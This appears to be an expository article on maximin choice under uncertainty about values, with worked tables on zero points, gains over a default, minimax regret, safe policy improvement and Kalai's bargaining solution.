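# Default and status-quo zero points in worst-case choice under uncertainty about values

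## Why a worst-case rule over values needs a zero point

A default zero point helps an agent choose when it does not know which of several utility functions is correct. The agent picks one option or policy, such as doing nothing, and gives it the value zero under every function. It then judges each alternative by how much better or worse it is than that default. The zero point matters most for worst-case rules, because they compare the levels of different utility functions, and a utility function on its own has no meaningful level. Versions of this problem arise in decision theory, moral philosophy and machine learning.

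### Utility functions and their arbitrary constants

Uncertainty about values can remain after every factual question has an answer. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members may know exactly how the tax would affect present and future people, and still not know how to weigh the two groups' interests. Each way of weighing them is a value hypothesis, a candidate for the correct utility function or, in machine learning, the correct reward function. The agent may have a credence (a degree of belief, usually a probability) in each hypothesis.

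A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. In the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, the numbers summarise an agent's preferences among gambles. If those preferences meet four consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the numbers.

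Many utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles. Adding a constant (the shift) to all of a function's values, or multiplying them all by a positive number (the scale), leaves every comparison between gambles unchanged. Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but the warmer of two days is the same in both, and so is the larger of two temperature rises. So saying that an option "is worth 30" is uninformative without specifying what is worth 0 and how big a unit is.

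Moral theories are usually thought to have the same freedom. According to the philosophy paper *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, the traditional assumption is that no privileged zero separates good from bad. Decision theorists generally think it is meaningless to ask whether one person's number for an option is higher than another's, and many philosophers have thought the same about the numbers that rival moral theories assign.

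### Choosing by the lowest score

The maximin rule makes this freedom a problem. The agent finds each option's lowest score across all the value hypotheses, then chooses the option whose lowest score is highest.

One reason to use a worst-case rule is that one may lack credences. MacAskill and colleagues mention, as an analogy from uncertainty about facts, that one might argue for maximising expected value when probabilities are definite and for maximin when one has no clue what they are. The same reasoning extends easily to values, where it is often hard to say what a probability would be based on.

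A second reason applies even when the agent has probabilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that treats the reward function its designer wrote only as evidence of what the designer wanted. In the main example, the designer tests the robot on grass and dirt and forgets that lava exists. Because the tests never involved lava, reward functions that penalise, ignore or reward driving over it all fit the evidence equally well. The robot ends up with a probability distribution over reward functions, but maximising expected reward under that distribution is the same as maximising the mean reward function. If the possible weights on lava average out near zero, the robot drives across as though lava made no difference, however uncertain it is about the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of reward functions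 and look for the route whose lowest score across the sample was highest.

The idea is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward-robust reinforcement learning as the search for a policy (a rule for how to act in each situation) that performs well against the worst reward function in a given set. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* includes a version for moral theories, which it describes as relatively pessimistic, and an optimistic counterpart that uses the highest score instead.

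### What a shift does to the choice

Suppose an agent has two value hypotheses and four options. Stay leaves things as they are; A, B and C are three ways of changing them.

| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| A | 30 | 45 | 30 | 37.5 |
| B | 14 | 53 | 14 | 33.5 |
| C | 12 | 56 | 12 | 34 |

Under maximin the agent chooses A. Suppose we subtract 50 from every score in the second hypothesis and leave the first unchanged. Under the second hypothesis, C still ranks first, followed by B, Stay and A, with the same gaps between them, so its description of what is valuable has not changed.

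| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2, minus 50 | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 30 | −5 | −5 | 12.5 |
| B | 14 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Maximin now selects C, and A has dropped from first place to last. An agent that weights the hypotheses equally and picks the option with the highest average chooses A both times.

Subtracting 50 from every option's score under one hypothesis doesn't change how the options rank by average. If that hypothesis has weight one half, every average falls by 25, and with any other weight *p*, every average falls by 50 times *p*. The subtraction can change the ranking by lowest score, because each option's lowest score comes from only one hypothesis, and the subtraction can change which one. In the first table, all four lowest scores come from hypothesis 1, so hypothesis 2 has no effect on the decision.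 In the second table, after the subtraction, all four come from hypothesis 2, which alone now determines the decision.

If the agent subtracts more than 31 but less than 41 from every score under the second hypothesis, B has the highest minimum score. So A, B and C can each win, depending on a constant that does not affect how either hypothesis ranks the options. Stay cannot win under any shift, because B and C both score higher than it under each hypothesis.

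Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into a single ranking, has exact terms for the difference. Its functions belong to people instead of hypotheses, but the arithmetic is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes level comparisons (whether one person's welfare under *x* is at least as great as another person's under *y*) from unit comparisons (how large one person's gain is relative to another's). A rule that adds up welfare needs only common units. Adding a different constant to each person's function doesn't change the ranking, provided the multiplier is the same for everyone. Maximin needs comparable levels, so any stretch or shift must be the same for every person's function.

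Averaging has the weakness that it depends on scale. Multiplying the values under the second hypothesis in the original table by 10 moves the best average from A to C. Maximin also depends on scale, and dividing those values by 10 makes it select C. But maximin needs level comparisons as well, which averaging does not. MacAskill and colleagues leave level comparisons out of their book, and the rule they defend, a form of expected-value maximisation, does not need them.

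Maccheroni's *Maxmin under risk* (2002) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a person's preferences among lotteries to match a rule that ranks each lottery by its lowest expected utility across a set of utility functions. He interprets the rule as describing a conservative decision maker who is unsure how to evaluate the outcomes. The theorem includes no separate zero point. It starts from the person's existing preferences and derives a set of functions to match them, so the choices the person is already disposed to make determine the functions' levels relative to one another. An agent that starts with two moral theories, or with a sample of reward functions, and wants to find out what to choose has no such preferences, so it has to get the levels from somewhere else.

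### Setting an action's features to zero

In the robot's case the arbitrary constant is harder to spot, because it comes from how an engineer encodes the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a route, such as how much of each terrain it crosses. A value hypothesis is then a list of weights. Somebody has to decide what counts as zero for each feature, but the decision doesn't affect a planner that maximises expected reward, because adding the same amounts to the features of every route doesn't change which route is best.

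An appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* shows that re-encoding the features can make a worst-case planner favour one action over another. If the features are re-encoded so that the second action's are all zero, that action scores zero under every list of weights. The first action's new score is its old score minus the second action's old score, so it is negative under any weights that favour the second action. If the sample contains even one such list, the first action's worst score is negative. The planner therefore takes the second action unless the first does better under every list in the sample.

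The same thing happens if the agent can choose only between options A and C from the table. Subtracting 12 from the scores under the first hypothesis and 56 from those under the second puts C at zero. A then scores 18 and −11, and because its lowest score is below zero, the agent chooses C. Subtracting 30 and 45 instead puts A at zero. C then scores −18 and 11, so the agent chooses A. In both cases, it chooses the option set to zero only because that option is set to zero. Re-encoding the features looks like one change to one set of measurements, but it subtracts a different amount from each hypothesis, like the separate shifts that moved the choice from A to C earlier.

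Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour clearly undesirable because the zeros of a feature encoding are typically arbitrary. They conclude that "Rewards need a reference point" and test several, including the robot's starting state. They also prove that shifting all the features in the training environment by a constant leaves the inferred distribution over reward functions unchanged, so the robot can learn from its evidence which weights are plausible, but not which reference point is right.

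### Candidate zero points

One possible zero point is each hypothesis's own worst option. In the original table, this means subtracting 10 from every score under the first hypothesis, where Stay is worst, and 45 from every score under the second, where A is worst. The lowest scores are then 0 for Stay, 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so maximin selects B.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed something close to this for moral theories that share no common measure. He would treat their worst available options as equally bad and their best as equally good, which settles both shift and scale. MacAskill and colleagues report Andrew Sepielli's objection that these anchors are arbitrary, since one could as well equate the theories' means and their maximums. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about a rule for comparing people that gives each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative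 1. He pointed out that it would be just as symmetrical to give the worst alternative 0 and make the sum over all the alternatives 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, lists further possibilities, including fixing each function's mean and minimum, or its variance. If an agent adds the functions up, only the scale set by such a method affects its choice. Under maximin the zero affects the choice too, so arbitrary anchors can do harm through both the scale and the zero.

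Another drawback of putting the zero at each hypothesis's worst option is that the zero can change when the list of options changes. Suppose the table had a fifth option that scored 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. Nobody would choose it, but it would be the worst option under the second hypothesis, so the agent would subtract nothing there instead of 45, and maximin would go back from B to A. MacAskill and colleagues trace most of the problems with Lockhart's proposal to its reliance on the best and worst options in the decision at hand. Putting the zero at each hypothesis's best option also makes it depend on the list. Maximin then becomes minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest shortfall from each hypothesis's own best option is smallest.

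A shared default avoids that dependence. The worst option under one hypothesis is often not the worst under another, so setting the zero at the worst option equates the value of Stay under one hypothesis with the value of A under the other. If Stay is the default, the agent sets Stay to zero under both hypotheses, and adding or removing other options does not move the zero. The agent still has to decide which option is the default, and it cannot derive that choice from the two columns of numbers.

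## Measuring every hypothesis from the default

Suppose the agent has chosen a default, *d*, and let Vᵢ(x) be the value of option *x* under hypothesis *i*. The gain over the default is the difference between two values under the same hypothesis:

Dᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − Vᵢ(d)

Maximin over gains finds each option's smallest gain across the hypotheses and chooses the option whose smallest gain is largest. In symbols, the agent picks the *x* that maximises minᵢ Dᵢ(x). With Stay as the default, the running example looks like this:

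| Option | Gain, hypothesis 1 | Gain, hypothesis 2 | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 2 |

B wins with a worst gain of 3. The agent would get the same answer by subtracting 10 from every score under hypothesis 1 and 50 from every score under hypothesis 2, then applying ordinary maximin. A has by far the largest single gain, but it scores lower than Stay under hypothesis 2, which rules it out.

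### What the rule guarantees

Adding a constant bᵢ to every value under hypothesis *i* does not change the gain, because the constant appears in both terms and cancels: (Vᵢ(x) + bᵢ) − (Vᵢ(d) + bᵢ) = Dᵢ(x). This holds even if the constants differ between hypotheses. So subtracting 50 from the scores under hypothesis 2, which moved plain maximin's choice from A to C, does not change this rule's choice.

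The chosen option is also never worse than the default under any hypothesis in the set. The default is available and its gain is zero under every hypothesis, so the chosen option's smallest gain must be at least zero. This proof depends on the default being available, and it covers only the hypotheses the agent listed. If the correct value function is missing from the set, B may be worse than Stay by that function, and applying the rule would not reveal this.

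An option passes if its gain is zero or more under every hypothesis. Multiplying all the values under hypothesis *i* by a positive number aᵢ turns each gain Dᵢ(x) into aᵢDᵢ(x), which has the same sign. So which options pass doesn't depend on the units. In the example, Stay, B and C pass.

Measuring from the default removes the dependence on shifts, but the choice among passing options still depends on the scale of each hypothesis. If we halve every value under hypothesis 2, B's gains become 4 and 1.5, and C's become 2 and 3. B's smallest gain is now 1.5 and C's is 2, so the agent chooses C. The agent switches from B to C when the multiplier on hypothesis 2 falls below two thirds.

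One could use the default only to screen options, and choose among those that pass in some other way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, treating the alignment of an AI model as a problem of combining many people's preferences. It sets a floor under each person's welfare and maximises a weighted total subject to the floors. If the floor is zero, nobody ends up worse off than under a random model. In the running example, with Stay at zero and equal weights, the agent would compare average gains of 3.5 for B and 4 for C, and choose C. This would keep the full guarantee, but the problem of scale would remain because averaging also needs a common unit.

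The same paper allows a looser floor, under which each person can lose at most a set fraction of the most they could gain. That fraction doesn't depend on units. Under hypothesis 2 the largest available gain is 6 and A loses 5, so A would be acceptable only if the agent set the fraction at five sixths or higher.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret also cancels shifts, because it sets the zero for each hypothesis at the value of the best option under that hypothesis. Here the zeros are A's value of 30 under hypothesis 1 and C's value of 56 under hypothesis 2. An option's regret under each hypothesis is how far its value falls below that zero.

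| Option | Regret, hypothesis 1 | Regret, hypothesis 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| A | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The agent picks A. Minimax regret gives the default no special status, and here it selects the one option that fails to match Stay under both hypotheses. The advantage of A is that the agent gets at most 11 less than it could have had, whereas with B it gets 16 less if hypothesis 1 is correct.

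The drawback of minimax regret is that its zeros depend on which options are available. Suppose a fifth option, E, scores 0 under hypothesis 1 and 70 under hypothesis 2. That raises the best score under hypothesis 2 to 70 and A's regret there to 25. B's largest regret is 17, C's is 18, Stay's is 20 and E's is 30, so adding E makes the agent switch from A to B, even though it does not choose E. E's gains over Stay are −10 and 20, so maximin over gains chooses B with or without E. Minimax regret also depends on scale. With the original four options, doubling the values under hypothesis 2 makes A's largest regret 22 and leaves B's at 16, so the agent chooses B.

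### Lotteries between options

So far the agent has had to pick a single option. If it can also choose at random with probabilities it sets itself, it can guarantee more than 3.

Suppose it takes A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The expected gain is 20p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 18p under hypothesis 1, and −5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 11p under hypothesis 2. Raising *p* increases the first gain and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 4/29. The expected gain is then 130/29, about 4.48, under either hypothesis.

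No other lottery over the four options does better. If hypothesis 1 has weight 11/29 and hypothesis 2 has weight 18/29, the weighted gain is 130/29 for A and C, 98/29 for B and zero for Stay, so no lottery's weighted gain can exceed 130/29. The smaller of a lottery's two expected gains is never above their weighted average, so it cannot exceed 130/29 either.

The best lottery therefore gives A about a 14% chance, even though A fails the test on its own. The guarantee covers only the expected gain, so if hypothesis 2 is correct and the draw lands on A, the agent ends up 5 below Stay.

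There is a good argument for requiring only an expected gain. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities rank gambles by expected value, so if the lottery has a higher expected value than Stay under hypothesis 2, it is better than Stay according to that hypothesis, even with its bad draws counted. An agent that still objects is adding its own caution to the attitude to risk already included in the hypothesis.

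But the agent has to commit in advance to carrying out the result of the draw. If A came up and the agent applied the rule again, it would be choosing between A and the other options, and it would refuse A. It would then keep redrawing until C came up and lose the benefit of mixing. The argument from expected value also assumes that each hypothesis ranks gambles by expected value, which a moral theory need not do. And some people would not accept the procedure. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, notes that negotiators who have a randomising device may prefer not to use it because they consider some issues too important to settle by gambling.

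The problem is worse when option E is available. The best lottery then puts 6/11 on A and 5/11 on E, and its expected gain is about 6.36 under both hypotheses. Neither A nor E passes the test. If hypothesis 1 is correct, the agent has a 45% chance of finishing 10 below the default, and if hypothesis 2 is correct, it has a 55% chance of finishing 5 below. Someone who chose the rule to avoid doing worse than the status quo probably did not want this result.

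A stricter version lets the agent randomise only among options that pass. Without E, the best such lottery puts 4/5 on B and 1/5 on C, for an expected gain of 3.6 under each hypothesis, and every possible draw is at least as good as Stay under both. This extra protection lowers the expected gain by about 0.88, which seems reasonable for a single irreversible decision. If the agent faces the same choice many times, with a fresh draw each time, its average result will be close to the expected one, so there is less reason to accept the lower gain.

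### The same rule when the dynamics are uncertain

In the machine learning paper *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) apply this rule to uncertainty about facts. They consider an organisation, such as a company or a hospital, that has data from running its current policy and wants a better one. Its managers won't deploy an untested policy without assurance that it will do at least as well as the current one.

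They model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. The rewards are known. The organisation estimates the transition probabilities from its data, and an error function bounds how far each estimate can be from the truth. Every set of transition probabilities ξ within those bounds is a hypothesis. Writing ρ(π, ξ) for the total discounted reward of policy π under ξ, and π_B for the baseline policy, they look for the π that maximises

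min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

The name "baseline regret" can mislead, because the comparison is with the current policy, not the best one. This is maximin over gains, so the safety proof above applies. The current policy scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the true probabilities lie within the bounds, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the current one.

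Petrik and colleagues contrast this with a standard test that accepts a new policy only if its worst return across the hypotheses is at least as high as the baseline's best return, even though the two returns can come from different hypotheses. In their example, the baseline makes a mistake in a state where the dynamics are known exactly, then takes the best action in a state where they are very uncertain. The optimal policy corrects the mistake and otherwise acts the same. If the uncertain state turns out well, the optimal policy returns 11 and the baseline returns 10. If it turns out badly, they return −9 and −10. The standard test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the improvement. When the uncertainty is large, even the baseline can fail this test against itself. Comparing the policies under the same hypothesis gives a gain of 1 in both cases, because the uncertainty changes both returns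 by the same amount.

For uncertainty about values, the standard test has a further flaw. Shifting every score under one hypothesis by the same amount can change which options pass. In the original table, Stay's best score is 50, and every option fails, including Stay, because none has a worst score that high. If we subtract 40 from every score under hypothesis 2, Stay scores 10 under both hypotheses, and B and C pass with worst scores of 13 and 12. The standard test agrees with the test on gains when the default has the same score under every hypothesis, and setting the default to zero under each one ensures this.

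Control engineers have found something similar. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) measures a controller's regret against an ideal controller that knows future disturbances. One version designs the ideal controller for the system the engineer assumes, and another redesigns it for each system that might be the true one. When regret was measured against the redesigned benchmark, a controller designed for that benchmark consistently did better than one designed for the fixed benchmark, especially when the true system was far from the assumed one. This benchmark changes with the hypothesis, so it is closer to the best option in minimax regret than to a fixed default, but the result also supports evaluating a controller and its benchmark under the same hypothesis.

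#### Randomised policies and computation

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Petrik and colleagues show that this is not always true when the goal is to maximise the guaranteed gain over a baseline. In their example, one action gains 1 under the first of two hypotheses and 0 under the second, and another action gains 0 and 1. Every deterministic policy therefore guarantees a gain of 0, while choosing each action with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected gain of 1/2. Since 1/2 is not a multiple of 0, they conclude that no constant factor bounds what an agent loses by refusing to randomise. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, asked why the bound should be a multiple and pointed out that an additive bound would not lead to the same conclusion. The criticism is fair, since the loss in the example is 1/2.

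They also bound how far the solution can fall short of the truly optimal policy. The shortfall never exceeds the baseline's own, and a second limit on it depends only on model errors along the paths that the optimal policy and the baseline take.

Finding the solution, or even evaluating one fixed policy, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. The difficulty comes from subtracting the baseline's return, because the worst hypothesis must be a single set of transition probabilities under which the new policy does badly and the baseline does well. If the organisation knows exactly what happens under the baseline, the baseline's return is the same under every hypothesis. The problem then reduces to ordinary maximin, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

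Their approximate algorithm takes advantage of that by assuming no error for the actions the baseline takes, keeping the error bounds for all other actions, and solving the easier problem. The assumption is plausible when the data came from running the baseline, because those actions then have the most observations. But two of the NIPS reviewers pointed out that the algorithm comes with no guarantee, so the safety proof applies only to the exact solution, not to the method people would actually run.

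The experiments are encouraging but small. One models customers moving through a website as a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows. Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm reliably improved on the baseline, and its advantage over the alternatives was greatest when there was little data. It kept to the baseline in states with large model error and changed the policy where the error was small. Solving the estimated model as if it were accurate could give a policy much worse than the baseline. The other experiment models buying and selling energy with a battery. It has 1,000 state–action pairs, but only the transitions among 10 price levels are uncertain. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, averaged over only 5 runs.

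#### What carries over to uncertain rewards

Petrik and colleagues say that extending their method to estimated rewards is straightforward. That is right for a reward such as profit, where the organisation knows the unit and is unsure of the amounts. All their hypotheses share a single reward function, so a gain of 3 is worth the same under any set of transition probabilities. Two moral theories, or two reward functions fitted to the same evidence, have no such common unit. Petrik and colleagues adopted the baseline to avoid needless pessimism. It also cancels shifts in each hypothesis's zero point, which is important when values are uncertain but unnecessary in their problem, where the hypotheses already share a zero point.

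The safety proof still holds, because it does not depend on the hypotheses being about dynamics. Randomising can also still help, as the lottery between A and C shows. The computational difficulty may not carry over. A NIPS reviewer observed that the hardness depends on how the problem describes the uncertainty, and that checking a policy against an explicit list of hypotheses takes time proportional to the length of the list. If the hypotheses are a finite list of reward functions and the dynamics are known, finding the policy with the largest worst-case gain is tractable too. A policy's gain under each reward function is then a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, and maximising the smallest of several linear functions is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

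The rule is still used for uncertainty about facts. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) study how to decide who should get job training or a preschool place when unrecorded factors may bias the available data. A parameter sets how strongly those factors could have influenced who took part. The researchers derive formulas for a policy's worst-case welfare and its worst-case improvement in welfare, and choose policies by maximising one of the two. On data from a US job-training study, a method that ignores hidden factors would train nearly everyone. As the allowance for hidden factors grows, the researchers' method selects a narrower group with more education and lower previous earnings.

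### Kalai's bargaining solution

Economists had arrived at the same formula decades earlier, in the theory of bargaining. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates the theory with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff the country will charge on European imports. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs each possible agreement would give the parties and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.

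Kalai (1977) introduced the egalitarian solution in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It selects the agreement that maximises the smallest gain over the disagreement point. If we replace the parties with value hypotheses and the disagreement point with the default, we get maximin over gains. Choosing a disagreement point is then the same problem as choosing a default, which we discuss later.

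Kıbrıs presents a proof, following Kalai, that the egalitarian solution is the only one with four properties:

- Weak Pareto optimality: no other feasible agreement is better for every party.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to one party's payoffs, including its disagreement payoff, adds the same constant to its payoff in the solution and changes nothing else.
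- Strong monotonicity: if more agreements become feasible and the disagreement point stays the same, no party ends up with less.

For two parties, the proof starts by using translation invariance to move the disagreement point to (0, 0). The egalitarian solution then gives both parties the same payoff, say *k*. We compare this problem with a smaller one whose feasible payoffs fill the square with corners at (0, 0), (k, 0), (0, k) and (k, k). Swapping the parties leaves the square unchanged, so symmetry requires equal payoffs, and weak Pareto optimality requires the corner (k, k). The original problem contains the square, so by strong monotonicity any solution with the four properties gives each party at least *k* in the original problem. In most cases no feasible agreement gives one party more than *k* without giving the other less, so the solution must be (k, k). A short extra step covers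 the remaining cases.

For value hypotheses, translation invariance means that shifts cancel. Symmetry means that the agent treats the hypotheses alike. This suits an agent with no credences but is harder to defend for one that thinks hypothesis 1 far more likely. Minimax regret and Lockhart's proposal lack strong monotonicity. In the running example with lotteries allowed, adding E raised the guaranteed gain from 4.48 to 6.36 under both hypotheses.

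Two features of bargaining theory fit uncertainty about values less well. First, negotiators can refuse an agreement that leaves them worse off than no deal, which is a strong reason to measure from the disagreement point. A value hypothesis has no veto, so the reason for protecting it has to be the agent's wish to avoid a loss if that hypothesis is correct. Second, the theory assumes that parties can throw payoffs away, so an agreement worth 2 and 6 can always become one worth 2 and 2.

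The second assumption matters for a property Kalai called step-by-step negotiation. Under this property, the parties can solve a smaller problem first, treat its solution as the new disagreement point, and still reach the same final result. In the running example, this works for an agent that begins with lotteries over Stay, B and C. It secures 3.6 under each hypothesis, and a further 0.88 when A becomes available, for the same total of 4.48. But suppose the agent can take only single options and starts with just Stay and C. It chooses C and makes C its new default. B is 3 worse than C under hypothesis 2, so the agent stays with C, although it would have chosen B if it had seen every option at the start. Lotteries don't remove the problem, because C is the best option under hypothesis 2 and any move away from it counts as a loss there. The agent could avoid this by giving up 4 of its gain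 under hypothesis 2 before going on, but it has no reason to.

#### The problem of units in bargaining

The egalitarian solution depends on units, just as maximin over gains does. Kıbrıs gives a case in which the European Union's payoff falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the tariff *t* rises from 0 to 1, while the candidate country's payoff rises from 0 to 1. No deal is worth 0 to both. The egalitarian solution is a tariff of 1/2. If we double the Union's payoffs, equal gains require 2(1 − t) = t, and the tariff becomes 2/3. The Union's preferences haven't changed, but it gets a worse deal because its gains are now counted as twice as large. In the running example, halving the values under hypothesis 2 had the reverse effect and moved the choice to C, the best option under that hypothesis.

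Economists who use the solution accept that it needs comparable units. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended it to groups in which some members can cooperate without the rest, and described its equal compensation as equal in "interpersonally compared utilities". Kalai's 1977 paper covers a family of proportional solutions, which give the parties gains in fixed ratios. Rachmilevitch notes that the egalitarian solution is the one that gives them equal gains. For an agent with two value hypotheses, choosing a ratio is the same as choosing an exchange rate between their units. Halving the values under hypothesis 2 has the same effect on the choice as leaving them unchanged and requiring twice as much gain under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1.

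Other bargaining solutions don't need an exchange rate. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains. Multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the chosen agreement stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get from any agreement the others would accept, then maximises the smallest of these fractions. *Maximin Relative Improvement*, a 2026 paper on fairness in machine learning, applies the same idea to a model that makes predictions about different groups of people. It proves that, for two groups, maximising the smallest relative improvement gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

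Neither of these solutions can decide between B and C when applied to single options in the running example. The product of the gains is 12 for both options, 4 × 3 for B and 2 × 6 for C. The largest gains among the passing options are 4 under hypothesis 1 and 6 under hypothesis 2, so B achieves all of the largest gain under hypothesis 1 and half of it under hypothesis 2, and C does the reverse. Maximin over gains preferred B only because of the units in the table.

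The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also makes the choice depend on the menu again. If we add an option that scores 10 under hypothesis 1 and 62 under hypothesis 2, its gains over Stay are 0 and 12. The agent wouldn't choose this option, but it raises the largest gain under hypothesis 2 to 12. B's smallest fraction drops to a quarter while C's remains a half, so the agent chooses C. Maximin over gains still selects B. To keep unchosen options from affecting its choice in this way, an agent has to get the exchange rate between its hypotheses from somewhere other than the menu.

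## When the rule keeps the default

Maximin over gains guards the agent against doing worse than the default, but as a result the agent often keeps the default. Suppose only Stay and A are available in the running example. A gains 20 under hypothesis 1 and loses 5 under hypothesis 2, so its smallest gain is −5 and the agent stays. A lottery doesn't help, because taking A with probability *p* changes the gains to 20*p* and −5*p*, and the second is negative for any *p* above zero.

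An agent that weights the hypotheses equally takes A, which has an average gain of 7.5. If hypothesis 1 has weight *w*, A's average gain is 20w − 5(1 − w), or 25w − 5, so Stay is best only if *w* is 0.2 or less. Maximin over gains makes the agent choose as though it gave hypothesis 1 a weight of at most 0.2, although it may have no reason to weight it so low.

### The exact condition for staying

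The same pattern holds for any finite list of options and hypotheses, provided the agent can use lotteries. Some weighting of the hypotheses makes the default optimal if and only if no lottery does better than the default under every hypothesis.

One direction is easy to prove. If the default is optimal under some weighting of the hypotheses, every lottery has a weighted average gain of zero or less. If a lottery's gains were all positive, their average would be positive too, so each lottery must have a gain of zero or less under at least one hypothesis.

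The other direction uses the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. Writing *q* for a lottery and *w* for a weighting, it implies that

max over q of [minᵢ Dᵢ(q)] = min over w of [maxₓ Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ(x)]

The left side is the largest gain the agent can guarantee. For each weighting, some option has the highest average gain, and the right side is the smallest of these highest averages. Neither side can be negative, because the default always gains zero. If no lottery gains under every hypothesis, the left side is zero, and so is the right. Under the weighting that makes the right side zero, no option has a higher average gain than the default.

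Lotteries are essential to this result. Suppose the agent has Stay, A and the earlier option E, which loses 10 under hypothesis 1 and gains 20 under hypothesis 2. Neither A nor E passes the rule on its own, so an agent limited to single options keeps Stay. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, give the definition that fits this case. An option is maximal if no alternative is better under every hypothesis, so a different weighting can support it against each alternative. Here *w* = 0.1 supports Stay against A, and *w* = 0.9 supports it against E. Once lotteries are available, a single weighting has to support Stay against every alternative. None does, because A beats Stay on average whenever *w* is above 0.2, and E beats it whenever *w* is below 2/3.

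Changing the units can change which weights support staying, but not whether such weights exist. If we halve the values under hypothesis 2, Stay beats A only when *w* is below 1/9. So 0.2 is a probability that would justify staying only if the two hypotheses share a unit.

### Opposed hypotheses

Suppose the agent adds a third hypothesis that reverses the second, with Stay worth −50, A −45, B −53 and C −56. Compared with Stay, B loses 3 and C loses 6 under hypothesis 3, and A still loses 5 under hypothesis 2. The agent therefore keeps Stay instead of choosing B as before.

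This happens with any value function and its negation. An option that gains *g* under one gains −*g* under the other, so its smallest gain is never above zero. Equal weights on the pair make every option's average gain zero, so they are the supporting weighting that the condition requires. Shrinking the new hypothesis's values doesn't help. If we divide them by 1,000, B still fails because it loses 0.003 under that hypothesis. B also fails if the agent finds the hypothesis very unlikely, because the rule ignores credences.

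The agent can still leave the default by taking one lottery, which gives a 6/11 chance of A and a 5/11 chance of C. This lottery has an expected gain of zero under hypotheses 2 and 3, and about 11.8 under hypothesis 1. Its smallest expected gain is zero, so the rule ranks it equal to Stay. An agent that breaks ties by comparing the other gains would take the lottery.

Exact opposites arise easily when an agent doesn't know which direction is good. An agent that allows every feature of the world to have any weight from −1 to 1 has included the negation of every hypothesis it considers. A related result in apprenticeship learning, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations, limits the system to matching the expert. The condition doesn't require exact opposites, which are rare among moral theories. In the carbon tax example, a hypothesis that counts only the interests of people alive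 now could rule out any tax that costs them something, whatever it does for later generations.

### Long lists of hypotheses

An agent can also keep the default because it has too many hypotheses. Suppose it has 50, and each independently gives an option a positive gain with probability 0.9. The chance that the option has a positive gain under all of them is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. With 10 hypotheses, it would be about 35%.

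Independence does most of the work in that calculation. In every row of the table below, each hypothesis favours 90% of options.

| How the 50 hypotheses are related | Share of options that pass |
|---|---|
| All agree about every option | 90% |
| Five groups of ten, with full agreement inside each group | 59% |
| Independent | 0.5% |
| Each option fails under exactly five hypotheses | 0% |

The hypotheses on a real list are probably not independent. Reward functions fitted to the same evidence will agree about most of what the evidence covers, and pointless suffering is wrong under most moral theories. Disagreement is more likely about unfamiliar options and those that take from one group to give to another, and for these the last row may be closer to the truth. The agent can also search for an acceptable option. Even if the hypotheses were independent, it would have about an even chance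 of finding one among 134 options, and it could design options to avoid known objections.

The number of hypotheses is also a poor measure of how cautious the agent will be. If a new hypothesis is a weighted average of old ones, an option's gain under it is the same average of its old gains, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The agent can therefore add thousands of such hypotheses without changing its choice, though adding a single extreme one can change it.

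### Bewley's inertia assumption

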